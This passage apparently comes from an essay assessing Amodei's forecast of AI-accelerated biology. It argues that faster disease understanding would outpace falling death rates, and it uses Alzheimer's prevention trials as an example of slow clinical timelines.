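The forecast is therefore much more believable for discoveries than for cures. Biologists might come to understand diseases ten times as fast for several years before this affected death rates. Infectious diseases are the most likely exception, as the COVID vaccines showed. Preventing Alzheimer's disease is much harder because it develops over decades. Unless researchers find and qualify an early marker that reliably predicts the disease, a prevention trial that began at the start of Amodei's ten years might not have a clear result by the end.
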